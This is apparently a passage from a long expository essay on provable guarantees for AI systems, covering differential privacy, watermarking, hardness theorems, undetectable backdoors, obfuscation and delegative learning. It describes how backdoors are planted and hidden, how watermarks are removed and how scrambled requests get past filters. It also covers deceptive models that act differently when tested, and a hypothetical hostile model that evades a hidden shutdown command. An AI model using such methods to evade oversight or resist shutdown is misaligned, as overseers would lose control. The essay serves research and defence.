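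Redwood's project nevertheless dealt with a property that no verifier can handle. Certifying the same classifier would require a formal definition of injury, or at least a precise set of sentences that the classifier must reject. That set would have to include the disguised descriptions of injury that the contractors invented, which nobody knew until the contractors wrote them.

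## Which provable guarantees are already used on large models?

Differential privacy limits how much a model can reveal about any one piece of its training data. Watermarking lets anyone with a secret key recognise the model's text. Both have exact definitions in the style of cryptography, and Google has applied both to language models. Neither makes a model aligned, since a private, watermarked model could still lie to its users. But their proofs work for networks of any size and don't require understanding the network, so it is natural to ask whether alignment could have similar guarantees.

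### Hiding one example among many

Language models memorise some of their training text, and attackers can get them to repeat it word for word. Differential privacy limits this by requiring training to give nearly the same result whether or not any one example was in the data. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use the standard definition. A randomised training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example, and every set $S$ of possible results,

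$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

This worst-case guarantee holds for every dataset, example and attacker, including an attacker who knows the training procedure, sees all the weights and controls the rest of the data.

With $\varepsilon=2$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 7.4. If an attacker's test for whether a passage was in the training data gives a false alarm 1% of the time, it can detect the passage at most 7.4% of the time, plus $\delta$. The Netherlands eScience Center's *Empirically evaluating privacy in machine learning II* (2025) explains that this limit applies to every possible test. If $\delta$ is negligible, an attacker who starts with even odds can become at most 88% sure that the passage was there, which is far from perfect secrecy.

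The $\delta$ allows for rare failures and has to be very small. A procedure that published one of its $n$ training examples at random would satisfy the definition with $\varepsilon=0$ and $\delta=1/n$, so Abadi and colleagues recommend a $\delta$ below $1/n$.

The simplest way to make a model private would be to train it normally and then add noise to the weights. The noise would have to hide the largest change that one example could have caused, and nobody has a useful limit on that for a neural network. A safe allowance would ruin the model. Abadi and colleagues instead limit each example's influence during training:

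1. Pick a random batch, giving every example the same small chance of inclusion.
2. Compute the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to each weight) separately for each example in the batch.
3. Shrink any gradient longer than a fixed length $C$ to exactly that length.
4. Add up the gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to the total for each weight.
5. Divide by the batch size and take an ordinary step of gradient descent.
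6. Add the privacy cost of the step to a running total.

Step 3 ensures that one example can shift the sum by at most $C$, whatever the network's current state, and the noise partly hides a shift of that size. The random batches also help hide the example, because the attacker doesn't know which steps used it.

The bound on total privacy loss depends on how good the proof is. Abadi and colleagues considered 10,000 steps with 1% of the data in each batch, $\sigma=4$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$. The best earlier theorem gave an $\varepsilon$ of 9.34, which allows a factor $e^\varepsilon$ of about 11,000. Their method of adding up the privacy loss across steps gave 1.26, a factor of about 3.5. The training run is the same, so the guarantee went from nearly useless to informative only because the proof improved.

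### A language model with a privacy guarantee

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, which has a billion weights and was then the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports an $\varepsilon$ of at most 2 and a $\delta$ of at most $1.1\times10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The noise does not grow with the batch size, so Google used batches of about 518,000 sequences to make the noise relatively small. The $\delta$ is roughly one over the number of sequences in the 13 trillion tokens of data. The definition alone would therefore allow publishing one random sequence in full, although Gaussian noise does not fail that way.

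The guarantee greatly reduces capability. VaultGemma scores 39.1% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test about how everyday situations continue, while Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size scores 61.0%. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the scores are 11.2% and 39.8%. Google says VaultGemma is about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

Private training can also make a model less truthful. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia articles it had not seen before and asked it to write articles on the same topics. For topics in AI, an automated checker judged 37.7% of its claims correct after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6% after private fine-tuning with an $\varepsilon$ of 8. VaultGemma also wrote less accurate articles than the ordinary Gemma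 models. Ramesh and colleagues found that the noise spreads a model's predictions over more tokens, which can make false statements more likely.

The guarantee applies to individual training sequences rather than to facts. In Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that VaultGemma has essentially not learned a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but can generally provide one that appears in many. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee covers each copy separately. The simplest bound for several copies multiplies $\varepsilon$ by the number of copies. Under that bound, the attacker whose test has a 1% false-alarm rate could detect a passage with two copies up to 55% of the time, and with three copies the bound no longer limits the detection rate.

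Google tested VaultGemma on about a million samples of its training text, giving it 50 tokens and checking whether it produced the next 50, and found no memorisation. Diwan, Wang and Alabi ran a similar test in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, using passages that appear at least five times in a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for an ordinary Gemma 2 model with twice as many weights. As Diwan and colleagues acknowledge, this does not contradict the theorem, because its guarantee does not cover repeated text. But someone who hears that a model is private may well expect it not to reveal a phone number, even one listed on five web pages.

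Even so, differential privacy does well on the four questions. It has a formal specification, needs no assumptions about what the network learns, and gives an informative bound for a billion-weight model. It has also changed what people build. According to *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software behind VaultGemma, Google has used that software internally to fine-tune models with several billion weights.

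### Marking text without changing the model

Aaronson devised his watermark in 2022, during a leave at OpenAI. A language model gives each possible next token $i$ a probability $p_i$, and ordinary software then picks a token at random with those probabilities. As Aaronson explained in an interview with Daniel Filan, his scheme replaces the random choice with one that depends on a secret key. A pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key, takes the candidate token together with the few tokens before it and returns a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1. The software picks the token with the largest value of

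$$r_i^{1/p_i}.$$

Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%, and their numbers are 0.5 and 0.95. The values are about 0.46 and 0.60, so the software picks the less likely token. If the second number were 0.9 instead, its value would be 0.35 and the likelier token would win.

To someone without the key, each token still appears with exactly the model's probability. If the $r_i$ are uniformly random, the chance that token $j$'s value falls below $x$ is $x^{p_j}$, so the chance that all of token $i$'s rivals fall below $x$ is $x^{1-p_i}$. Averaging over token $i$'s own value gives

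$$\int_0^1 p_i\,x^{p_i-1}\,x^{1-p_i}\,dx=p_i .$$

The watermark therefore does not make the text worse, which surprised people when Aaronson first explained it.

Anyone with the key can recompute the number $r$ for each token in a text, without the prompt or the model, and add up $\ln\frac{1}{1-r}$. This score averages 1 per token in ordinary text. It is higher in watermarked text, because the software tends to pick tokens with large $r$. If the model gives two tokens a probability of one half each at every step, the average is 1.5. A text of 100 tokens then scores about 150 instead of 100, a difference of five standard deviations.

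If the model is instead 99% sure of every token, the same separation takes about 11,000 tokens. Aaronson proved that the number of tokens needed grows as $\ln(1/\alpha)/h^2$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable error rate and $h$ is the average entropy, or uncertainty, per token. A list of the first 200 prime numbers has almost no entropy, so it can barely be watermarked. Aaronson reported in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* that a few hundred tokens were enough for typical text in OpenAI's prototype.

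Someone who collects many replies could still notice a pattern, because the same few tokens always lead to the same pseudorandom numbers. In 2023 Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir defined a stronger property, undetectability, which requires that no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the watermarked model from the original, even after many queries of its choice. Their scheme generates each reply with ordinary randomness until the text contains enough entropy, then uses that opening to set the pseudorandom numbers for the rest, so those numbers practically never repeat. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) cover proofs that the scheme is undetectable, finds its own watermark and does not flag other text. The proof of undetectability is a reduction showing that anyone who could detect the watermark without the key could break the pseudorandom function.

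Only the holder of the secret key can check a text for the mark. If the company published the key, people could edit a text until the mark disappeared, or put the mark on text the model didn't generate. Aaronson told Filan that he did not know how to let everyone check the mark while only the company could insert it. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) gives a way to do this by hiding a digital signature in the choice of tokens, provided that every stretch of text has enough entropy.

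OpenAI never used Aaronson's watermarking scheme. Aaronson recalls that the company worried, among other things, that customers would dislike it and move to a competitor. Google published its own method in October 2024, according to Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025). Aaronson describes the version in Gemini, part of a system called SynthID, as extremely similar to his. But people have to apply to Google to use the detector, and few get access, so it is little help to a teacher who suspects an essay was written by AI.

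### What a determined editor can do

Aaronson's watermark survives small edits, because changing a few words leaves most short runs of tokens intact. But translation removes it, for example when a student asks for an essay in French and puts the result through a translation program.

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved that no watermark can withstand every such attack, under two assumptions. The attacker must be able to judge whether a changed text is still as good an answer to the prompt. The attacker also needs a way to make small random changes that often preserve quality and that, repeated enough times, can lead to almost any other good answer. The attacker keeps making changes and rejects those that lower the quality. A detector with few false alarms can flag only a small share of all good answers, so this random walk almost certainly ends at an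 answer the detector does not flag. The attacker does not need the key or any knowledge of how the watermark works.

The theorem is so general partly because the final text does not have to mean the same as the original. A cheating student, for example, only needs another essay that would get the same grade. Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on three watermarks, including one with the same sampling rule as Aaronson's. The attack used a small language model to replace short spans of text, and it lowered the average detection score for all three watermarks below the usual threshold. GPT-4 judged the originals only slightly better than the altered texts.

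Their assumptions are plausible for essays and should become more so as models get better at judging quality. The second assumption fails when a prompt has only one good answer, but such a prompt also leaves no room to insert a watermark. Watermarks that survive only copying and light editing can still make cheating less convenient and help developers keep AI-generated text out of training data.

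### Why nobody has to understand the network

Both methods apply to something the designer controls. The clipping rule works for any gradient the network produces, and the sampling rule works for any probabilities. Theorists could therefore choose a procedure they knew how to analyse, much as Regev chose his equations. Aaronson describes his scheme as a "cryptographic wrapper" around the model. He had looked for a project that OpenAI could deploy, that addressed a real safety concern and that theory could help with, and had feared that none existed.

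The proofs still assume that the software carries out the procedure correctly. *JAX-Privacy* warns that this is hard to achieve and audit because the parts of a private training program depend closely on each other. But engineers can at least inspect and correct such a program.

Because these guarantees don't depend on the network, they also contribute little to alignment. An ideal watermark leaves the probability of every reply unchanged, so a model that tends to deceive people will do so just as often. Differential privacy only limits how much adding or removing one example can affect the outcome of training. If the rest of the data would produce a deceptive model, training on all the data can produce one too without violating the definition.

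### Could alignment properties take this form?

Some properties relevant to safety can already be proved for large models. Differential privacy limits what an attacker can achieve by planting text in the training data. Suppose that without the planted text, one training run in a million would produce a model with some dangerous habit. With $\varepsilon=2$, one planted sequence can raise this to at most about 7 in a million. Five can raise it to at most about 2.2%, and with seven the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Developers can also put software around an AI agent that limits how much money it spends or which files it opens, and prove that these limits hold whatever the model does.

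A guarantee against deceptive alignment could take a form similar to differential privacy. It would require that, for every two situations that differ only in whether someone is testing the model, the probability of any action differs by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. This would be very valuable, because good behaviour in tests would then be evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. But to enforce it with noise, a designer would have to know which features of a situation reveal a test and add noise to them. A capable model might recognise a test from the date, the tone of a question or a suspiciously tidy problem. Adding noise to every possible clue would also remove information the model needs to do its job.

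Honesty and harmlessness are even harder to guarantee, because they depend on what an output means and what it causes. A wrapper that blocks harmful replies needs some way to recognise harm. A list of forbidden words would be as easy to evade as the password filter. With a trained classifier like Redwood's, the guarantee depends on what the classifier learned, and the wrapper was meant to avoid that kind of dependence. Aaronson recalls that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, would praise his concrete projects and then ask for "the mathematical definition of goodness", which Aaronson could not give. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, is also a procedure designed by people, but whether it leads to true answers depends on how the trained debaters behave.

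## Do impossibility and hardness theorems bind the networks that training produces?

Theorists have proved that, if some widely held beliefs about computation are true, no efficient method can verify every neural network, learn every network from examples, or find every hidden flaw. But these theorems rule out only methods that work in every case. A developer might still succeed with the networks that training produces, so it matters where the hard cases would come from.

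### Verifying and learning in the worst case

Verifying a network is hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. In the satisfiability problem, the task is to find true-or-false values that meet every condition on a list, such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". No known algorithm solves all such puzzles efficiently. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one neuron can check this condition by computing

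$$\max\big(0,\;1-a-b-(1-c)\big),$$

which is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. Another neuron adds up the results for all the conditions. The network then outputs 0 on some input exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could always tell whether a network ever outputs 0 could therefore solve every puzzle. With 100 variables, trying every input would take about $10^{30}$ runs.

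If the network outputs 0 on some input, a single run on that input proves it, but if it never outputs 0, there may be no short proof. Safety claims are usually of this harder kind, because they are claims that no bad input exists.

Learning is hard for a different reason. Under standard assumptions, fairly small networks can compute pseudorandom functions like the one in Aaronson's watermark. If an efficient learner could use examples from such a network to predict its outputs on new inputs noticeably better than chance, it could also tell those outputs from coin tosses, and the function would not be pseudorandom. So no efficient learner succeeds, even though a small network fits the data perfectly. Kearns and Valiant proved a similar result for shallow logic circuits, assuming a certain problem in number theory is hard.

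Gradient descent would also fail on data like these. It succeeds on photographs and text because a photograph's label does not depend on its pixels the way an encrypted message depends on its key. The theorems therefore do not help predict how well training works on natural data, which, as Kosoy noted, presumably have some helpful structure.

Verification may still be hard even if training is easy, because a learner needs only one network that does well on average, while a verifier has to rule out every bad input. Verifiers settle most competition problems on small networks, so worst-case hardness doesn't stop them there. For a large language model, nobody knows whether a proof of some useful property would have to be extremely long or whether researchers just haven't found a short one.

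### A claim that nobody can certify alignment

Some papers apply these theorems directly to alignment. For example, *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, argues that no procedure for certifying alignment can be at once sound (it never certifies a misaligned system), complete (it never rejects an aligned one) and fast.

The argument relies partly on the hardness of verification, which Katz and colleagues proved for a standard type of network in 2017, and partly on Rice's theorem. By this theorem, no algorithm can always decide whether what a program computes has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. The theorem applies to programs with unlimited memory, and Agarwal concedes that deployed language models, with their limited context and precision, fall outside it. It also doesn't rule out proofs about particular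 programs. People have proved that MergeSort sorts every list, even though no method can decide this for all programs.

The preprint's remaining argument is that a fast verifier can only try finitely many inputs, so it can't rule out a failure on the others. Agarwal illustrates this with a classifier that outputs 1 whenever its input, a number between 0 and 1, is above a threshold. The classifier counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those numbers, so a tester who tries none of those inputs can't tell them apart. But the threshold is the classifier's only parameter, and a verifier that reads it can check directly whether it is at most 0.05. Verifiers for neural networks also read the weights, so this argument does not apply to them.

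The hardness theorem still implies that no fast procedure gives the right verdict on every network, unless a very widely held belief in complexity theory is false. But it does not rule out a fast, sound verifier that rejects many safe networks and accepts one that is good enough to deploy, which would still be useful to a developer.

### Planting a backdoor that nobody can detect

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only on certain inputs, called triggers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are impossible to detect with feasible computing power. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it slightly, for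 instance in the last digits of the requested amount. The company could sell this service to applicants.

What the bank can detect depends on its access. Black-box access only lets it run the model, while white-box access also lets it read all the weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues showed how a company can put a backdoor in any model and hide it from a bank that has black-box access. Their method uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a small circuit that checks whether part of the input contains a valid signature and, if it does, flips the model's answer. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. Seeing many inputs that trigger the backdoor would not help it make a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that this kind of backdoor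 can survive gradient descent, so retraining the model for a few more steps may not remove it.

This result relies only on a standard cryptographic assumption, and it shows that black-box testing can never rule out a backdoor in a model from an untrusted source. But a bank that reads the weights could find the circuit. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Choi and Wu, 2026) also describes a simple remedy for a bank that knows which part of the input the circuit checks for the signature. The bank can overwrite that part of every input with random values.

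For white-box access, the 2022 paper covers only special kinds of network. The main one uses random Fourier features, which are quantities of the form

$$\phi_i(x)=\cos\big(2\pi\langle r_i,x\rangle\big),$$

where $\langle r_i,x\rangle$ multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. The entries of each $r_i$ are random numbers that stay fixed, and training only decides how to combine the features. The company follows the bank's training procedure exactly but tampers with the random numbers. In the version that Choi and Wu present, it picks a secret vector $s$ and chooses every $r_i$ so that $\langle r_i,s\rangle$ is very close to a whole number. Adding $s$ to an input then hardly changes any feature. For example, if $\langle r_i,x\rangle=0.2$ and $\langle r_i,s\rangle=3$, the feature is $\cos(2\pi\times0.2)\approx0.31$ before the change and $\cos(2\pi\times3.2)\approx0.31$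 after it. The model therefore gives the same answer for two very different inputs.

The bank would have to solve a continuous version of learning with errors to distinguish the random numbers from ordinary ones. This is as hard as worst-case lattice problems, so the proof relies on much the same assumption as modern lattice encryption. Goldwasser and colleagues gave a similar construction for a more common type of network with one hidden layer, based on the difficulty of finding a large group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph.

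### What was wrong with the 2022 construction

Aaronson mentions that Sam Gunn, Miranda Christ and Neekon Vafa had pointed out technical issues with the 2022 paper, and he thinks further work is needed to clarify the situation. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) explain one of these issues and credit Christ and Gunn with finding it. In the construction based on continuous learning with errors, anyone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as the backdoor does. The bank still could not detect the backdoor, but the key would give the company no special power.

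The proof of undetectability still holds despite this criticism. The problem is closer to a failure of specification. The 2022 paper defined what it means for a backdoor to be hidden and to work, but did not analyse whether this construction gave its owner an advantage over everyone else.

Bogdanov and colleagues repair this with a different construction, which also works for networks of any depth. It requires whole-number inputs in a limited range, such as pixel values. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ input values into $m$ numbers, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. The trainer chooses the first layer together with a secret vector $z$, so that adding $z$ to any input barely changes the network's output. Pairs of inputs with such similar outputs exist in any network of this kind, because the first layer maps so many inputs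 to so few numbers, but finding them without the secret would mean solving a hard lattice problem.

The advantage of knowing $z$ is at least about

$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\,\beta},$$

where $\beta$ measures how much the later layers can stretch differences. For a photograph with 150,528 values and hundredfold compression, this comes to about $10^{26}/\beta$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The trainer can find pairs with outputs that many times closer than anyone else can.

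The new backdoor is hard to detect even for an observer with unlimited computing power who reads every weight. The observer's detection rate can exceed their false-alarm rate by at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With hundredfold compression, this limit is about 10 percentage points, so an observer who starts with even odds could guess correctly at most 55% of the time. To reduce the limit to 1 point, the first layer would have to compress the photograph to about 15 numbers, which would leave little information for a classifier to use. The theorem therefore gives the trainer an enormous advantage, but only moderate secrecy at realistic sizes.

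These white-box backdoors are in random weights that training never changes. They are strong evidence against trusting a company that supplies those weights, but little evidence about weights that gradient descent finds. The gap between the two cases may be narrowing, since Bogdanov and colleagues mention another 2026 construction that puts a backdoor in an already trained image classifier and hides it from observers with limited computing power.

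### Obfuscation

A more general way to hide a backdoor is obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that reading its code reveals nothing useful beyond what the program does. Cryptographers usually work with a weaker property, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, nobody with feasible computing power can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. Barak and colleagues began studying this property in 2001, and in 2021 Jain, Lin and Sahai showed how to achieve it under well-studied hardness assumptions.

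If a trainer can obfuscate a whole network, white-box access is hardly better than black-box access. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) uses obfuscation to extend undetectable backdoors to any training procedure followed by an obfuscation step. But Bogdanov and colleagues call such constructions far from practical. Honest networks must also contain obfuscated circuits, or the obfuscation itself would expose the dishonest trainer. No developer releases such networks today, and a buyer could refuse one.

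### Catching the trigger instead

A buyer doesn't always have to decide whether a model has a backdoor. It may be enough to notice when somebody uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function $f$.
2. Chance picks a trigger from that distribution.
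3. The attacker writes a new function $f^*$ that disagrees with $f$ on the trigger, but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, including the full code, and must decide which.

The random trigger is essential because an attacker who could choose both functions after seeing the trigger could sometimes swap the roles of the clean and backdoored functions, and nobody could tell which was the original.

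A defender with unlimited computing power can win by learning the function again. They run the suspicious function on many ordinary inputs, train a fresh function on the answers, and check whether the two agree on the input they were given. The fresh function is unlikely to reproduce the backdoor, because the examples hardly ever include an input that the attacker changed. The defender repeats this and takes a majority vote. If the functions have a capacity of one million, in the sense used for generalisation bounds, and the attacker may change at most one input in a billion, each vote needs about 200 million examples and the defender wins about 98.5% of the time. Christiano and colleagues prove that this strategy is essentially optimal when computing power is unlimited, and that defence then works reliably only if $\varepsilon$, the fraction of inputs the attacker may change, is much smaller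 than one divided by the capacity.

With limited computing power, the same method works for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn. Some classes, such as decision trees, have a much faster defence. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no questions to its input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. Suppose the inputs are random strings of bits, the tree has at most 1,000 leaves, and the attacker may change the output on at most one input in a trillion. The original and altered trees must then use at least 40 questions in total on the trigger. If they used fewer, more than one input in a trillion would follow the same two paths and have its output changed. The original tree uses 20 or more questions on at most about 0.1% of inputs, so the altered tree nearly always uses at least 20 on the trigger. The defender therefore only has to run the tree once on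 an input and count the questions.

For general circuits, however, the attacker wins. The attacker starts with an obfuscated program that computes a pseudorandom function with a one-bit output. In the backdoored version, they replace the key with one that works everywhere except on the trigger, and write the wrong answer for the trigger into the program. The modified key does not reveal the right answer, and obfuscation hides that the program treats one input differently. A defender who has the code and the trigger can then do little better than guess at random. Christiano and colleagues leave open the cases in between, such as shallow circuits, which no efficient algorithm can learn under the usual assumptions.

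Deceptive alignment motivated this work. In the analogy, $f$ is a cooperative model, $f^*$ is a deceptive one, and the trigger is an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating. Christiano and colleagues point out that the analogy is flawed because the game's trigger is random, whereas a deceptive model's behaviour depends on its architecture and training data. If ordinary training produced the deception once, retraining may produce it again, so the relearning defence is suspect for deceptive models. Counting a decision tree's questions is more promising because it examines how the model reached its answer, but nobody has a comparable method for large networks.

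### Removing what nobody can find

A backdoor that nobody can detect may still be removable. In the loan example, the bank could supply the random numbers for training and require the company to prove that it used them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest this, but note that such proofs take far more computation than training alone. The approach also fails if the company provides expertise as well as computers, because there is then no standard procedure to check.

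The noise in randomised smoothing can also disable a trigger, but only if the defender knows roughly how much the trigger changes an input. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that changes the input more.

Some methods remove errors without any such knowledge. Vafa (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, explains the idea with a calculator that gets a few sums wrong. To add 595 and 1,431 safely, the user picks a random number $r$ and enters $(595+r)+(1431-r)$ instead. The answer is the same, but the sum is now random, so the calculator probably gets it right. If the user repeats this with several different values of $r$, the most common answer is almost certainly correct, wherever the errors are.

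This also works for polynomials. Suppose the true function is a polynomial of degree 4 over a finite number system, and a model gets at most one input in 15 wrong. We can draw a random line through the input of interest and run the model at five other points on the line. Each point is random on its own, so all five answers are right at least two-thirds of the time, and five correct values determine the polynomial along the whole line, including at the original input. But the method requires knowing that the true function has this kind of structure, and nobody knows of a structure that would let us correct a language model's answers this way.

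Backdoors can be removed, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use them for safety. Aaronson imagines a model with a hidden shutdown command that the model itself could not find in its weights. He notes that a hostile model could still avoid shutdown, for instance by running inside a program that blocks anything resembling the command, or by training a successor without it.

### Filters and agreement

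Many AI products use separate filters to block harmful prompts and replies. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that such filters face fundamental computational barriers. If a filter has less computing power than the model it protects, for example, a user could scramble a harmful request so that the model can decode it but the filter can't, and the model could scramble its reply in the same way. A filter that refuses everything that looks scrambled could still miss such messages, because text can carry a hidden signal and look ordinary, as it does with undetectable watermarks.

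The paper concludes that a system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgement, so alignment has to be part of the model. This is reasonable for filters that treat the model as a black box and are supposed to catch everything. It does not apply to a filter that reads the model's internal computations, or to software that limits what an AI agent can do without interpreting any text. Nor does it show that filters are useless, because most people who try to misuse a model are not experts in cryptography.

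In a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference on AI, Aran Nayebi considers a group of agents, including people and AI systems, who must approximately agree on a list of objectives. He proves that with enough objectives or enough agents, they must communicate a large amount, regardless of their intelligence or computing power. He therefore recommends agreeing on a few priorities instead of trying to encode all human values. This advice is sensible, but the theorem is a weaker obstacle than the word "impossibility" suggests. A developer who wants an AI system to respect a few firm limits has a short list of objectives, and ordinary disagreements may require far less communication than the lower bound, which applies to the hardest ones.

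### Who would supply the hard case?

Sceptics can fairly object that these theorems prove only that bad cases exist. Training on natural data is not adversarial, as Shlegeris argued, and there is no reason to expect it to build a logic puzzle or a signature checker into a network. The usual reply is that the theorems still matter if a person can build a bad case or if training selects for one.

People can build the hard cases that these theorems describe. The filtering result is the most relevant to current products because users choose every word of their prompts. A dishonest trainer can also add a backdoor to any model in the form of a signature checker. The theorem that nobody can find this backdoor applies only to black-box testing, but white-box access to a large model may not help much in practice, because nobody knows what most of its weights do. Someone who downloads a model from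 an untrusted source should therefore assume that it might have a backdoor, even though the white-box theorems do not cover it.

The argument that training selects for hard cases is weaker. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated programs, but find it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in an informal sense. Developers could make this worse by training a model against a detector, which Christiano worried may leave only the failures that the detector misses. But the model would have to fool only that detector, not every efficient one, so how likely this is remains an empirical question that a theorem about the best possible detector does little to answer. The hardness results don't make the risk less serious, either. Developers can also watch the whole training process, which gives the defender information that the game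 leaves out.

Hardness results are most useful against claims that a method always works. A company that says its scanner can find any backdoor by testing a model must be wrong, unless digital signatures are insecure. If obfuscation is possible, no efficient detector can find triggers in all possible networks. Researchers can use these theorems to avoid looking for such methods and to see which condition they have to change. They can restrict the kind of network, control the randomness in training, or clean the inputs instead of inspecting the model.

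Goldwasser and colleagues describe undetectable backdoors as a serious obstacle to certifying that a network resists small changes to its input. The backdoor theorems also have a more encouraging consequence. If a training method produces networks that nearly always pass an efficient, sound verifier for this property, then nobody can undetectably plant a backdoor with a trigger close to every input in networks trained by that method. A network with such a backdoor could never pass, so the verifier would expose it.

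## What has the learning-theoretic agenda achieved?

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is an attempt to build a mathematical theory of agents that people could use to prove that an AI system is safe. She told Petillo that by "agent" she means any system that has goals, learns a detailed model of the world, and uses that model to make long-term plans. This covers people as well as machines. The agenda is meant to replace this informal description with an exact definition.

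The agenda starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of a perfect agent. AIXI treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how the world works, gives simpler programs more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, because some of those programs never finish and no algorithm can always tell which. It would not be safe either, since it would pursue whatever reward its designer wrote down. In much of her research, Kosoy tries to repair AIXI's defects. She has published theorems about two of them: AIXI is not guaranteed to avoid mistakes it cannot undo, and it assumes that one of its hypotheses is a true description of the world.

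### Why low regret does not mean safety

A regret bound limits a learner's total loss relative to the best expert, but not the damage from any one mistake. Hedge's bound of about 107 over 10,000 rounds would let it make about 107 more full-sized mistakes than that expert. That is fine for recommending news articles, but a surgical robot might kill someone with its first mistake.

Most regret bounds for agents whose actions have lasting effects avoid this problem through their assumptions or their definition of regret. Some assume that the environment has no traps. Others divide time into episodes and either reset the environment after each one or measure the loss in each episode relative to the best the learner could do from its current state. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) points out that a learner can fall into a trap and still have low regret under the second approach,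 because its later losses are measured only against what it can achieve from inside the trap. Algorithms with such guarantees for broad classes of environments explore at random, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter.

An agent can reliably avoid traps only if it gets some information from a source other than trial and error, whatever algorithm it uses. Suppose it must press one of two buttons in every round. One gives a reward of 1 each time and the other ends all rewards forever, but the agent does not know which is which. Whichever button it is more likely to press first could be the one that ends rewards, and in that case its expected regret over $T$ rounds is at least $T/2$.

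### Delegating to an adviser

In delegative reinforcement learning, that source is an adviser. In each round, the agent either acts or lets the adviser act, then sees which action was taken and what happened next. Kosoy assumes that the adviser never takes an action that destroys long-term value and that, in every situation, it takes the best long-term action with probability greater than $\varepsilon$. The adviser need not be an expert. If no action is dangerous, someone who picks actions at random would qualify, so the agent has to learn to do better than its adviser.

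The agent starts with $N$ hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the adviser's behaviour. It then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a hypothesis at random, according to its current beliefs.
2. For a fixed number of rounds, plan to take the action that would be best if this hypothesis were true.
3. Before each action, check whether the adviser might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If not, delegate.
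4. Update its beliefs after every round, and drop any hypothesis that has become very unlikely.

The check in step 3 keeps the agent out of traps. Since the adviser never enters a trap, any action the adviser might take is safe. If the adviser might take an action under every remaining hypothesis, that action is safe in the real environment, unless the agent has wrongly dropped the true hypothesis.

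Rewards in Kosoy's theorem count for less the later they come, by a factor of $\gamma$ per round, so the agent in effect plans about $1/(1-\gamma)$ rounds ahead. With regret scaled to lie between 0 and 1, she proved that if $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, the agent's regret under any of the $N$ hypotheses is at most

$$C\left[N^6\,\ln N\,\Big(\frac1\varepsilon+A\Big)\,(\bar t+1)\,(1-\gamma)\right]^{1/4}.$$

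Here $A$ is the number of actions, $C$ is an unspecified constant, and $\bar t$ is roughly how many rounds of reward the agent can lose to a non-fatal mistake. The bound approaches zero as the agent plans further ahead, even if the environment has traps. The number of delegations grows only as the fourth root of the planning horizon.

The bound is weak at realistic scale. With ten hypotheses, ten actions, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, a $\bar t$ of 9 and $C$ assumed to be 1, it is vacuous for any horizon below 460 million rounds. It reaches 0.1 at a horizon of 4.6 trillion rounds, or about 146,000 years at one round per second. With a hundred hypotheses, the horizon would have to be two million times longer. Kosoy expected that other kinds of bound were possible, for example in terms of the number of states instead of hypotheses.

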